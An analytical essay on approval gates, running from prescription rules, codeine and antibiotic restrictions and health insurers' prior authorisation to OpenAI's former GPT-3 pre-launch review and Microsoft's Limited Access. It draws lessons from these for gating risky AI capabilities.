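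Peltzman argues that requiring prescriptions can increase the use of strong drugs. Someone with back pain has to choose between the pharmacy and the doctor before knowing which drug would help. At the pharmacy, most people will pick something mild because they know they could misuse something strong. When the law stops pharmacies from selling strong drugs without a prescription, the pharmacy has less to offer and more people go to the doctor. Doctors know how to use strong drugs, and they prescribe them more readily than patients would have chosen them.

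Harm could rise as a result. Suppose that 100 people treat themselves and 20 of them take a strong drug. A prescription rule then sends all 100 to doctors, who give the strong drug to 60 of them and halve the risk to each. The total harm from the drug rises by half, because three times as many people take it. The patients may still be better off overall, since strong drugs also relieve more pain. The net-gain formula leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that a gate can only reduce use.

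### Peltzman's comparison of countries

Peltzman (1987), in *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions*, looked for these effects in international data. Many countries had prescription laws that pharmacies ignored, so he asked people and organisations familiar with drug retailing where the rules were enforced in practice. Because the richest countries all enforced them and the poorest could not, he concentrated on middle-income places between 1970 and 1980. Nine enforced the rules, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, and 13 did not, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand.

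Deaths from non-viral infectious diseases were a quarter as high in the places that enforced the rules. But those places were also richer, and Peltzman found no statistically significant gap after adjusting for income and other differences. Poisoning deaths were about equal in the two groups. Since richer places normally have fewer of them, he concluded that enforcement had raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100%. Total drug consumption did not differ with enforcement, but people in the enforcing places took over 50% more of the drugs that need a prescription in the United States, which fits his theory that doctors lead patients to stronger drugs.

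The poisoning result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rates were about the same. With only 22 places, a few unusual ones could change the estimate a lot. Governments also chose whether to enforce the rules, perhaps partly in response to their own drug problems, and those that did may have recorded causes of death more carefully. Peltzman calls the evidence "necessarily crude and tentative". Death rates also leave out most of what strong drugs do for patients, such as relieving pain and disability.

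American history doesn't settle whether requiring prescriptions reduces poisonings. Accidental poisoning deaths fell by about two-thirds in the four decades before 1938, to roughly 10 per million people a year, but the rate had more than doubled by the mid-1970s. Peltzman attributes most of the rise to the many powerful drugs that came onto the market after the war. He also notes that patients were already buying about a third of their drugs on a doctor's prescription before any general rule required it, so the rule can be credited only with the checks that would not have happened otherwise.

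This evidence is too weak to show that prescription rules kill people, but it makes it hard to assume that they save many lives. It is also a reason to look at cases where a single rule changed on a known date.

### Low-dose codeine in Australia

Australia made such a change on 1 February 2018, when it stopped pharmacies from selling low-dose codeine, a mild opioid painkiller, without a prescription. In 2013, Australians bought 56% of their codeine painkillers over the counter, according to *Dental opioid prescribing rates after the up-scheduling of codeine in Australia*. Some buyers became dependent on products that combined codeine with ibuprofen, and heavy use of these products can cause stomach bleeding and kidney failure.

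Painaustralia's *Codeine use and harms in Australia* summarises the results of a University of Sydney study of national codeine sales and calls to the New South Wales poisons centre, which receives about half of the country's poisoning calls. The researchers counted only calls about deliberate overdoses. They left out the 13 months between the government's announcement of the change in December 2016 and the change itself, because doctors and patients might already have been adjusting. They then estimated how far monthly sales and calls had jumped from their earlier trends.

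| Measure | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of low-strength codeine | −87% | −89% to −86% |
| Sales of high-strength codeine | −4% | −20% to +15% |
| Overdose calls, all codeine | −51% | −79% to −23% |
| Overdose calls, high-strength codeine | −37% | −82% to +8% |
| Overdose calls, other opioids | −4% | −33% to +24% |
| Overdose calls, all opioids | −36% | −51% to −20% |

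These are large effects, and the fall in calls about all opioids suggests that most people who might have overdosed on codeine did not switch to another opioid. But the estimates for substitutes are imprecise, and a rise of almost a quarter in calls about other opioids would still fit the data. The researchers also followed the calls for only a year and had no comparison region where codeine was still sold without a prescription.

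Evidence on milder substitutes is mixed. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* followed regular codeine users and found that their doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen were lower a year after the rescheduling. Sales data had suggested that purchases of both drugs rose. These findings could both be true if occasional codeine users switched to ordinary painkillers while regular users cut down. The same paper cites an international review that found that substitution is common when governments tighten access to a medicine. For example, tighter US rules on the opioid hydrocodone reduced its use but led doctors to prescribe more of other opioids.

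Overall codeine use and codeine overdose calls both fell by about half. This is roughly what would happen if the rule reduced everyone's use but doctors were no good at identifying who was at risk. The figures don't prove that this happened, but they show no sign that doctors selected patients as carefully as people usually expect of a gatekeeper.

The rule probably deterred far more legitimate use than the 5% in the earlier worked example. Patients seem to have lost little as a result. *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia* points out that there is limited evidence that a low dose of codeine adds any pain relief to paracetamol or ibuprofen, and that effective alternatives without opioids exist. An authorisation requirement that reduced legitimate use by 87% would be much harder to justify for a capability that users couldn't replace, such as software that finds flaws no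 other tool can find.

### Antibiotics in Brazil and Mexico

Antibiotics differ from codeine because their misuse harms people other than the user. Each use gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, and they can infect people who never took the drug. In 2010 Brazil and Mexico began enforcing existing laws that required a prescription for antibiotics. Mexico's government argued that self-treatment with antibiotics during the 2009 influenza epidemic had delayed the diagnosis of life-threatening complications. Brazil acted more quickly after deaths from resistant bacteria in its hospitals.

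Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico*, analysed quarterly retail sales from 2007 to mid-2012. They used sales of blood-pressure drugs, which the new enforcement did not cover, to control for changes in the economy and the drug market. Antibiotic consumption fell by 1.35 standard daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in Brazil and by 1.17 in Mexico. By a rough calculation from their figures, this was 17% and 12% of average winter consumption before enforcement.

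Enforcement had about the same estimated effect in Brazil and Mexico, but a comparison group is needed to see this. Over the whole period, consumption rose from 5.7 to 8.5 doses in Brazil and fell from 10.5 to 7.5 in Mexico. From those figures alone, a reader would conclude that enforcement had failed in Brazil and worked very well in Mexico.

Other research supports the finding for Brazil. Moura, Boszczowski and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Restricting Over-the-Counter Sales of Antimicrobial Drugs*, estimated a larger fall, of 1.87 doses, in private pharmacies. A systematic review, *Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales*, lists five Brazilian studies that all found lower total sales, though one suggested that sales of fluoroquinolones, a powerful class of antibiotics, had risen.

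The falls in sales look small compared with the share of antibiotics that had been sold without a prescription. *Country data on AMR in Brazil* cites an estimate that this share was 46% in Brazil before the law. If pharmacies had turned all those customers away, sales would have fallen by nearly half, so most of the customers must have obtained a prescription or found a pharmacy that didn't require one. Mexico is harder to judge because estimates of the share range from 18%, in *Country data on AMR in Mexico*, to about 40%.

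To keep their customers, Mexican pharmacies put doctors' offices inside the shop or next door and sent people who asked for antibiotics there to get a prescription. According to Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues, market consultants had recommended these offices "to avoid losses from antibiotics sales". Nobody had yet studied what the doctors in them prescribed, but requiring approval prevents very little if the approver says yes to almost everyone who applies.

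Still, Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues found some indication that the rules had reduced unnecessary antibiotic use. A winter peak in sales suggests that people are taking antibiotics for colds and flu, which are viral and don't respond to them. After enforcement began, the gap between winter and summer sales narrowed, particularly in Mexico. The researchers measured sales but not resistance, so the size of the public benefit remains unknown.

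Chile's experience suggests that part of the effect can wear off. The country began enforcing prescription requirements for antibiotics in 1999, with a public education campaign and the help of pharmacists, and consumption fell by 5.56 doses, about four times the fall in Brazil. The government did not keep up the campaign, and consumption began to climb again in 2002.

### Patients' autonomy and harm to others

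Some philosophers object to prescription rules even where the rules improve health. They argue that if a patient's authority over her own body lets her refuse a drug that her doctor recommends, even when refusing will kill her, it should also let her buy a drug that her doctor advises against.

Critics of prescription requirements argue that the usual reasons for informed consent also support a right to self-medication. Although a doctor knows what a drug does to the body, the patient knows more about the rest of her life and may reasonably accept a medical risk for a benefit that isn't medical, as people do when they have cosmetic surgery. The choice is hers even if she chooses badly. The critics would keep expert advice and laws against mislabelled drugs, but would let an adult buy a drug after talking to a pharmacist or declining the advice. People who feared addiction could ask pharmacies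 not to sell to them, as some gamblers ask casinos to keep them out.

One reply to the argument for self-medication is that a right to refuse treatment protects a person from unwanted interference but does not oblige anyone to sell her a drug. Another is that informed consent is valuable mainly because it makes patients better off, so the argument depends on what happens to patients who get drugs without a prescription. Critics of the rules rely on Peltzman for evidence that getting drugs this way would do no harm. The Australian results suggest that it would, at least for an addictive drug with good substitutes.

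The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that even if Congress took away the FDA's power to require prescriptions, the threat of lawsuits would push makers of unusually dangerous drugs to insist on a doctor's approval. Manufacturers would then set the restrictions themselves, somewhat as AI companies do today, though it is unclear whether lawsuits would push AI companies as hard.

The autonomy objection is strongest for a drug that can harm only the person who takes it, and much weaker for antibiotics. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold can accept the risk of side effects for themselves, but not the risk of a resistant infection on behalf of strangers. Supporters of a right to self-medication generally concede this and compare restrictions on antibiotics to quarantine. However, harm to others does not by itself justify a prescription requirement, and the modest falls in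 Brazil and Mexico leave some doubt about whether the benefits there outweighed the drawbacks.

Most AI gates, like prescription rules for antibiotics, are meant to protect third parties. An exploit harms the server's owner rather than the person who asked the model to write it, and people identified by a camera in a crowd have not agreed to the search. The user cannot consent on their behalf, so a provider can restrict these capabilities without treating the user as incompetent to run their own life. The objection would be stronger against a rule that stopped adults from asking a chatbot about risks that only they would bear.

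The comparison with antibiotics is still imperfect, because most people who misuse them do so by mistake. They want to get well, and a doctor who explains that they have a virus may persuade them not to take antibiotics. A criminal who wants an exploit knows what it is for and will lie to get it.

### What a doctor has that an AI gatekeeper may lack

Doctors can take a patient's temperature or order a blood test, and patients usually have a reason to be honest because they want the right treatment. An AI gatekeeper relies mostly on documents, which a malicious applicant can falsify. A reviewer could call the owner of the server that an applicant claims to be testing, but that takes time and doesn't show what the applicant will do with the exploit afterwards.

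Even requiring a real examination can do more harm than good. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes the abstract of a study of rules that require doctors to examine patients physically before prescribing. Such rules make it harder to obtain prescription drugs illegally, but they also block many forms of remote medicine. The study found that deaths from injury fell by 6.7%, or 2.5 per 100,000 people, while deaths from disease rose by 1%, or 8.5 per 100,000. If both estimates are right, the rules led to about six more deaths per 100,000 people. The study compared similar places rather than running an experiment, so other differences may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that counting only the misuse a stricter check prevents can miss a larger harm.

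A doctor who prescribes recklessly can also lose their licence, and doctors usually earn nothing extra from the sale of the drug. A reviewer at an AI company has no comparable licence to lose, and the company earns money from the customers it approves. Mexico's pharmacy clinics suggest that a licence may not be enough when the seller of the drug provides the doctor. To copy this part of medicine, an AI company would have to give the decision to someone outside the company whose reputation or livelihood depended on making it well.

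Finally, a prescription specifies a dose. Clinical trials have shown what that dose does to most patients, and the supply runs out. These limits are far from perfect even for tablets. *Dental opioid prescribing rates after the up-scheduling of codeine in Australia* identifies leftover tablets from legitimate prescriptions, passed on by family and friends, as the main source of opioids for non-medical use. It also reports that 40% of Australian deaths from prescription opioids between 2001 and 2011 involved a valid prescription of oxycodone, a strong opioid, for pain unrelated to cancer. An exploit has no dose, because the program that a tester runs once against a client's server can attack thousands of others with the same flaw, and copying it uses nothing up. A gatekeeper who approves only one exploit may therefore permit much more harm than a doctor who prescribes only one packet of tablets.

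## Prior authorisation by health insurers

A prescription allows a pharmacist to supply a drug, but it doesn't oblige the patient's insurer to pay for it. For many expensive drugs, scans and hospital stays, American insurers require prior authorisation, which means they pay only if they approved the treatment for that patient in advance. Patients may still buy the treatment at full price, but many can't afford to.

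Insurers use prior authorisation mainly to control spending. They restrict some drugs for safety, but more often they check whether the patient needs the treatment or could manage with a cheaper one. The evidence is therefore less useful for judging whether requiring approval prevents harm than for judging how many people the paperwork deters, how often reviewers are wrong, and what each decision costs.

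### One request, from form to appeal

The doctor makes the request, not the patient. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical form for a drug. The form has yes-or-no questions about why the doctor chose a restricted drug over an unrestricted one and what the patient has already taken, and the insurer usually wants medical records to support the answers. A reviewer then takes one to five working days to decide. According to an industry survey cited in the paper, doctors make 17% of requests when they first prescribe, and the rest begin after the patient has encountered the restriction, for example at the pharmacy counter.

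Requests for scans go through similar steps. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, describes a patient with a 1.5 cm growth on an adrenal gland. Eight months after the discovery, the insurer received a request for a follow-up MRI costing about $300. It refused because its own criteria called for a wait of at least a year for growths smaller than 2 cm.

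A patient in this position can go without the scan, pay for it or appeal to the insurer. In this case, the insurer reversed its decision on appeal. Doctors who examined the file for the inspector general concluded that the original request had already shown that the scan was necessary to find out whether the growth was malignant. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, had no rule that tied the timing of a scan to the size of the growth.

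### A natural experiment in Medicare's drug plans

It is hard to measure how much prior authorisation reduces the use of a drug. Insurers tend to restrict expensive drugs that few people take anyway, and patients may avoid plans that restrict the drugs they need. Brot and colleagues dealt with both problems by studying low-income patients in Medicare's drug coverage, which private companies provide. When one of these patients doesn't choose a plan, the government assigns one at random from those that charge them no premium. It does the same if the patient's plan later closes or its premium rises above what the government subsidy covers.

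These plans restrict different drugs. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine available plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required prior authorisation for it. Low-income patients paid almost nothing for a covered drug in any plan, so price could not explain why use differed between plans.

Brot and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2015 to compare patients in the same region and year whom the government had assigned to plans with different rules for the same drug. About 91% of patients stayed in their assigned plan. To keep the comparison random, the researchers compared patients by assigned plan and then adjusted for those who had switched plans. They also adjusted for restrictions on similar drugs.

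Prior authorisation reduced the share of patients who took a drug by 26.9% and spending on that drug by 21.9%. Other drugs of the same type replaced only about half of the lost use.

Refusals probably account for only a small part of this fall. Brot and colleagues had no records of individual requests, but earlier studies put the refusal rate between 1.5% and 15%, and they chose 4% as their main assumption. Of every 100 patients who would have taken an unrestricted drug, about 73 still take it when the insurer requires authorisation. With a 4% refusal rate, the insurer turns down about three of the other 27, and about 24 never apply. Even with a 15% refusal rate, about half of the 27 never apply. Brot and colleagues suggest that some patients learn of the restriction at the pharmacy and never go back to their doctor. An insurer can therefore greatly reduce use even if it approves nearly every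 request.

### Savings, paperwork and lost treatment

To estimate the effect on total spending, Brot and colleagues modelled how patients choose among similar drugs and simulated a ban on prior authorisation. The ban would have raised drug spending by about $96 per patient a year, or 3.6%, and saved about $10 in paperwork. They based the paperwork figure on an industry survey, which estimated that a request costs the doctor's office $18.53 and the insurer $3.95. The total of $22.48 is close to the $20 per decision in the earlier worked example, but the applicant's side pays more than four-fifths of it. The drug savings from prior authorisation would still roughly cover the paperwork if each request cost $200 and insurers refused 15% of them.

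This small amount of paperwork deterred as many patients as a charge of $441 per prescription would have. One likely reason is that doctors have to fill in the form but gain little from approval, since the benefit goes to patients.

The $96 is a gain only if the treatment patients gave up was worth less than it cost. Brot and colleagues estimated its value from a separate group of patients, who used more drugs when they joined the low-income scheme and their drug prices fell to almost nothing. If prior authorisation deterred the patients who valued the drugs least, the lost treatment was worth about $56 per patient a year, less than the net saving of $86. If it deterred patients at random, the loss was about $207. The result therefore depends on how well prior authorisation singles out the patients who value the drugs least, which the data don't establish.

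Prior authorisation showed some signs of good selection. It reduced use less for drugs with large expected benefits, such as antidepressants and diabetes drugs, and for patients who were already taking the drug. But it reduced use more among older patients, non-white patients and people with chronic illnesses. The sickest patients were at least more likely to get a substitute. Among those with five or more chronic conditions, 79% of the deterred use moved to a similar drug, compared with 38% among patients with none.

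Also, much of Medicare's saving is lost income for drug companies. Society as a whole saves only the cost of making the drugs and raising the taxes that pay for them. Under the pessimistic assumption that the drugs cost nothing to make, Brot and colleagues found a net social saving of only $18 to $38 per patient, less than the value of the lost treatment in either case above. The true saving is higher because making drugs does cost something, but the $96 overstates society's gain.

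The effect on health is unclear. Brot and colleagues estimated that restricting every drug a patient took in one year would lower the patient's risk of dying the next year by 3%, but their data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 14% rise. Prior authorisation reduced the use of drugs that insurers usually restrict for safety, such as controlled substances, by less than it reduced the use of other drugs. The study did not measure whether these restrictions prevented any misuse.

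The results would not hold if insurers restricted every drug. In a simulation that extended prior authorisation to all unrestricted drugs, the added paperwork cost more than the added restrictions saved, and 91% of the patients deterred from those drugs took no substitute. Insurers had mostly restricted expensive drugs with few users. Restricted drugs made up 3.6% of prescriptions in 2015 but 20% of spending. These findings fit the earlier model, in which most of a gate's administrative cost comes from reviewing people who would get approval anyway.

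Some critics want to end prior authorisation altogether. *Ban Prior Authorization* (Garden-Monheit and Freer, 2026), a brief for the American Economic Liberties Project, calls it a strategy to raise profits by denying necessary care. The Medicare study suggests that a ban would increase drug spending by much more than it would save on paperwork. But the study doesn't settle whether insurers deny necessary care, and it covers drugs, not scans or hospital stays.

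### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

More recent figures for those services come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide hospital and medical cover in place of the government's own plan. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they can increase their profits by paying for less care.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, uses figures that insurers reported to the government. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds results from two June 2026 reports by the inspector general on care after a hospital stay.

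| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Insurers denied most requests for the two most expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay, which treat people who are recovering from strokes or have several serious conditions. An initial denial delayed this care by five to six days on average. Many members also pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

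The outcome may depend partly on who reviews the request. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026) reports that individual insurers denied between 0.4% and 23% of nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's data for June 2024. The hospital trade group AHA reports that one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of these requests and denied 14% of those it processed, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. Some of the variation could reflect differences between patients, but all these insurers must cover what Medicare covers.

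Insurers that require more requests don't necessarily deny more care. Elevance received 3.0 requests per member in 2024 and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth received 1.0 and denied 12.8%, so both denied about 13 requests per 100 members. Most of Elevance's additional requests may have been for care that reviewers rarely refuse, though the figures don't show how many people each insurer's rules deterred from asking.

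### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

Insurers reverse four out of five appealed denials, but that rate doesn't measure how many denials are wrong overall. Patients and doctors appeal only a small share of denials, and they are probably more likely to do so when they have a strong case. In 2024, insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of all denials, and nobody appealed another 3.6 million. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if none were, and the appeal figures alone can't narrow this range.

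Even these limits hold only if every appeal was decided correctly. KFF points out that a doctor may win by supplying a document missing from the original request, in which case the first refusal may have been correct. An insurer may also give in to keep a case from reaching an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. But an insurer that rejects an appeal may be repeating its mistake.

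The inspector general's 2022 report avoided the problem by using a random sample of the denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file and sent it to a doctor if the case depended on medical need. A panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors counted a refused service as medically necessary.

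The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Often the insurer had applied its own stricter criteria, as with the MRI scan, or had asked for documents that it didn't need or already had. Insurers had reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in the same year, so that rate would have greatly overstated the error rate. According to Advisory Board (2022), insurers reversed their decision in only about 3% of cases, so most of the wrongful denials stood.

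Insurers objected to the emphasis on denials. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes their trade association, AHIP, which noted that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. The inspectors had found fault with 33 of 247 denials, or 13%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. If insurers denied 5% of requests and 13% of those denials were wrong, they wrongly refused about one request in 150. That rate is low, but for these 15 insurers it would mean about 85,000 wrongful denials a year.

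Some of the 13% may not have broken any rule, because Medicare's guidance at the time was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria. Since 2024, federal rules have barred these insurers from using prior authorisation to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. The 2022 report also examined only denials, so it does not show how often insurers wrongly approved requests, which is the error that matters most when authorisation controls access to a dangerous capability.

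### Gold carding and AI-assisted review

Since insurers approve more than nine requests in ten, some of them exempt doctors with a good record of following their rules. This practice, known as gold carding, replaces per-use authorisation with standing access. The insurer judges the doctor's past requests, and the doctor can then order the treatment for later patients without asking. UnitedHealth has introduced a national gold card programme. Under a similar Medicare rule from December 2025, suppliers of certain medical equipment can qualify for exemption if reviewers have approved at least 90% of their requests.

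Gold carding, which exempts doctors with high approval rates from review, saves paperwork, but those rates may be partly a result of the review. Doctors who expect a reviewer to read their requests have less reason to send weak ones. The Medicare drug study suggests that much of the effect of prior authorisation comes from requests that doctors never make, and an exempt doctor might start ordering those treatments. An insurer can limit its losses by checking some of the doctor's later orders and withdrawing the exemption if the doctor's standards fall.

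A good approval record is weaker evidence when the aim is to stop a rare, deliberate attack. A doctor who often orders unnecessary scans will have a poor approval rate, but someone planning a single cyberattack could make harmless requests until they qualified for an exemption.

Medicare is also testing whether technology can help with the reviews. On 1 January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial uses tools such as AI to review requests for services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Before the trial, traditional Medicare required prior authorisation for only a few services. KFF reports that requiring it for one of these, routine non-emergency ambulance transport, saved about $650 million over four years.

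Savings alone would not show that AI-assisted review works well, because a system that refused more requests of every kind would also save money. A better test would be to have doctors re-examine a random sample of both its approvals and its denials, whereas the inspector general's review covered only denials.

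## Approval of each application by OpenAI and Microsoft

When OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it approved customers' applications one at a time because nobody knew what they would do with it. Unlike the treatments medical insurers review, whose uses doctors already know, GPT-3 could attempt almost any task involving English text. Microsoft later did something similar for facial recognition and synthetic voices. These were among the first commercial AI approval processes to consider a customer's purpose. OpenAI ended its general review after less than three years, while Microsoft still has its own.

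### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications

Customers used GPT-3 through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers partly so that it could withdraw access from anyone who misused it, which it could not do with its earlier open-weight model, GPT-2.

Developers first joined a waiting list to experiment with the model, then needed OpenAI's approval for each product before releasing it to the public. They applied through a form called the *Pre-Launch Review Request*, where they described the product, its users, its safeguards, and how much text a user could enter and get back. They also supplied a video of up to two minutes for each feature, which had to show how the product handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually replied within two working days with an approval, a refusal or a request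 for more information.

Reviewers considered how risky the product was and whether OpenAI supported that kind of use. A key factor was how open-ended the product was. A product that lets people generate large amounts of text on any subject is easy to use for spam or astroturfing, in which fake accounts imitate a grassroots campaign. A developer could reduce the risk by restricting topics, limiting the length of answers, filtering the output or having a person check it.

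The sample program in *Exploring GPT-3*, Packt's handbook for developers, answers questions only from a file that the developer has supplied. This restriction put it in a class that OpenAI's guidelines described as almost always approvable, but OpenAI did not permit programs that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Chatbots had separate guidelines, and *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that a chatbot might encourage self-harm or persuade users to believe harmful things about groups of people.

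Approval gave the developer ongoing access for that product. A dishonest developer could also easily film a harmless demonstration as evidence and change the product later. OpenAI therefore needed some monitoring after launch even while it reviewed applications.

The waiting list also kept out people who posed little danger. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for a separate academic programme but started with very few researchers, prioritising work on fairness and representation. Most of the others were probably waiting because OpenAI lacked capacity, not because it had judged them dangerous.

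### From prior review to monitoring

OpenAI removed its requirements in stages.

| From | What a developer had to do before launching a product |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Get through the waiting list, then obtain approval for the product |
| 18 November 2021 | Obtain approval for the product |
| 25 October 2022 | Submit a short form, then launch without waiting for an answer |
| 9 November 2022 | Nothing, apart from following OpenAI's policies |

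OpenAI (2021) said it could end the waiting list because its safeguards had improved, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. Tens of thousands of developers were already using its models. It banned some content outright, such as adult material, because its software could not yet reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones.

OpenAI announced the end of pre-launch review on 1 March 2023, several months after making the change. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives two dates for the change, both in the autumn of 2022. Between those dates, developers filled in OpenAI's *App Registration*, a shorter form on which they confirmed that they were following the rules and attaching an identifier for each end user to their requests. The identifiers could help OpenAI trace abuse to one person without cutting off everyone who used the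 same product.

OpenAI said in its March announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, that it removed the review because its automated monitoring had improved. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, a spokesperson said the company also dropped the review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". OpenAI would now monitor developers' traffic and investigate products that looked suspicious.

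As with prior authorisation, the high approval rate is a weak argument for ending the review because it leaves out people who never applied. OpenAI had published guidelines on what it would refuse, so the developer of a tweet generator had little reason to apply. Other developers may have added safeguards to pass. To judge what the review achieved, OpenAI would have needed to compare misuse before and after it ended, but its announcements contain no such comparison.

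The argument from monitoring is stronger, because monitoring software can examine what people do with the product, whereas a reviewer saw a short video and a description. *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, quotes a notice in which OpenAI predicted that the change would prevent misuse more effectively. That is plausible for spam, because a spammer needs many messages and OpenAI can cut off access partway through. It is less plausible for a capability where a single answer, such as a working exploit, can do serious harm. In the same March announcement, OpenAI limited how long it keeps API customers' data to 30 days by default, with stricter options for some. This protects privacy but may restrict how far back an investigator can look.

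### Microsoft's Limited Access

Microsoft introduced its approval process, Limited Access, on 21 June 2022. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* lists the cloud services for which customers must register and obtain approval.

| Service | Features that require approval |
|---|---|
| Face API | Identifying a person, and verifying that a face belongs to a particular person |
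| Computer Vision | Recognising celebrities |
| Video Indexer | Recognising celebrities and identifying faces in video |
| Custom Neural Voice | The "Pro" features, for creating a synthetic version of someone's voice |
| Speaker Recognition | All features |

Most of the list seems to have remained in effect. In March 2026 Microsoft still required registration for the Face service and for both Video Indexer features, and in April its guidance still directed customers who wanted custom voices or speaker recognition to a registration form.

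Microsoft required approval for only some features. It withdrew others that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph, and customers could still use the rest without registering. It had already barred US police departments from its facial recognition services in 2020.

The main question on the form is how the customer will use the service. The customer selects from a list, and Microsoft offers the restricted features only for listed uses. Microsoft also verifies that the customer is eligible, and advises allowing ten working days for a decision. Approval for a custom voice covers only the selected uses that Microsoft approved, and Microsoft may later ask the customer to verify the information again. The customer must guarantee that the person whose voice it copies has given explicit written permission.

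This last condition deals directly with the person at risk, which few gates can do, but someone planning a fraud could give the guarantee falsely.

A fixed list of uses makes decisions quicker and more consistent, but it excludes valuable uses that Microsoft didn't foresee. Microsoft also restricts who can apply. It offers the Face service only to partners and "managed customers", meaning those that already work with its account teams, and in 2025 it was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. Reviewers therefore don't have to investigate companies Microsoft doesn't know. But a small company outside these groups cannot apply, even if its product is harmless, so refusal figures would not include it.

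When Limited Access began, Microsoft gave existing customers a year to obtain approval. Those without it were to lose access after 30 June 2023. The delay let businesses keep using the service while they applied, but it also let any customer already misusing facial recognition continue for another year.

### Sensitive Uses reviews inside Microsoft

Microsoft also reviews its own employees' projects. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD, defines a sensitive use as one that could significantly affect people or society, for example a person's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Software that helps decide who gets a loan would probably count. Employees must report such projects to the Office of Responsible AI, which defines the categories of sensitive use and can require further steps.

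A specialist team within the office handles the cases. Senior executives oversee the wider programme through a Responsible AI Council, whose leaders include Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Because the applicants and reviewers work for the same company, reviewers can see technical details that no outside customer would share, but they may feel pressure to approve a profitable project.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, or a little under two per working day. About 30% concerned systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers. Over the same period, the company checked nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, which is product approval. The share involving AI agents is unclear because the report applies a figure of about 30% to the Sensitive Uses cases in one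 place and to the 2,500 releases in another.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 77% of the cases on which the team advised in 2024 concerned generative AI. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) mentions growth in cases from healthcare and the sciences and describes the team's work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that a review often changes a project instead of stopping it. Microsoft's controls on synthetic voices, for example, came out of a Sensitive Uses review. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023) reported that Microsoft also claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific applications.

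### Why one gate closed and the other survived

OpenAI had far more potential applicants than a company that accepts only managed customers, but the cost of reviewers alone probably doesn't explain its decision. About six full-time reviewers could have handled 20,000 products a year if each review had taken half an hour. But OpenAI was planning for much faster growth, and developers could not launch while they waited for approval.

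OpenAI's rules were hard to write because the possible uses were so varied. According to its changelog, OpenAI revised its guidelines seven times between February 2021 and June 2022, including to add rules for computer code and to reorganise the guidelines by type of application. Microsoft had only a few functions to cover, such as matching a face to a name, so it could list the acceptable uses on a form.

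Monitoring is also better at detecting misuse in text. A fraudulent email often contains signs of the fraud, whereas a request to match two photographs may look the same whether the customer is unlocking an office door or tracking a former partner. Microsoft may not be able to infer the purpose of such a request from the traffic, so it has more reason to establish the purpose beforehand.

Commercial pressure pushed OpenAI towards removing the review. According to TechCrunch, the company reportedly expected $200 million of revenue in 2023, after investors had put in more than $1 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that one of its biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". GPT-3 and its successors were OpenAI's main product for developers, whereas facial recognition was one of many services that Microsoft sold, so Microsoft could probably afford to lose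 some facial recognition customers.

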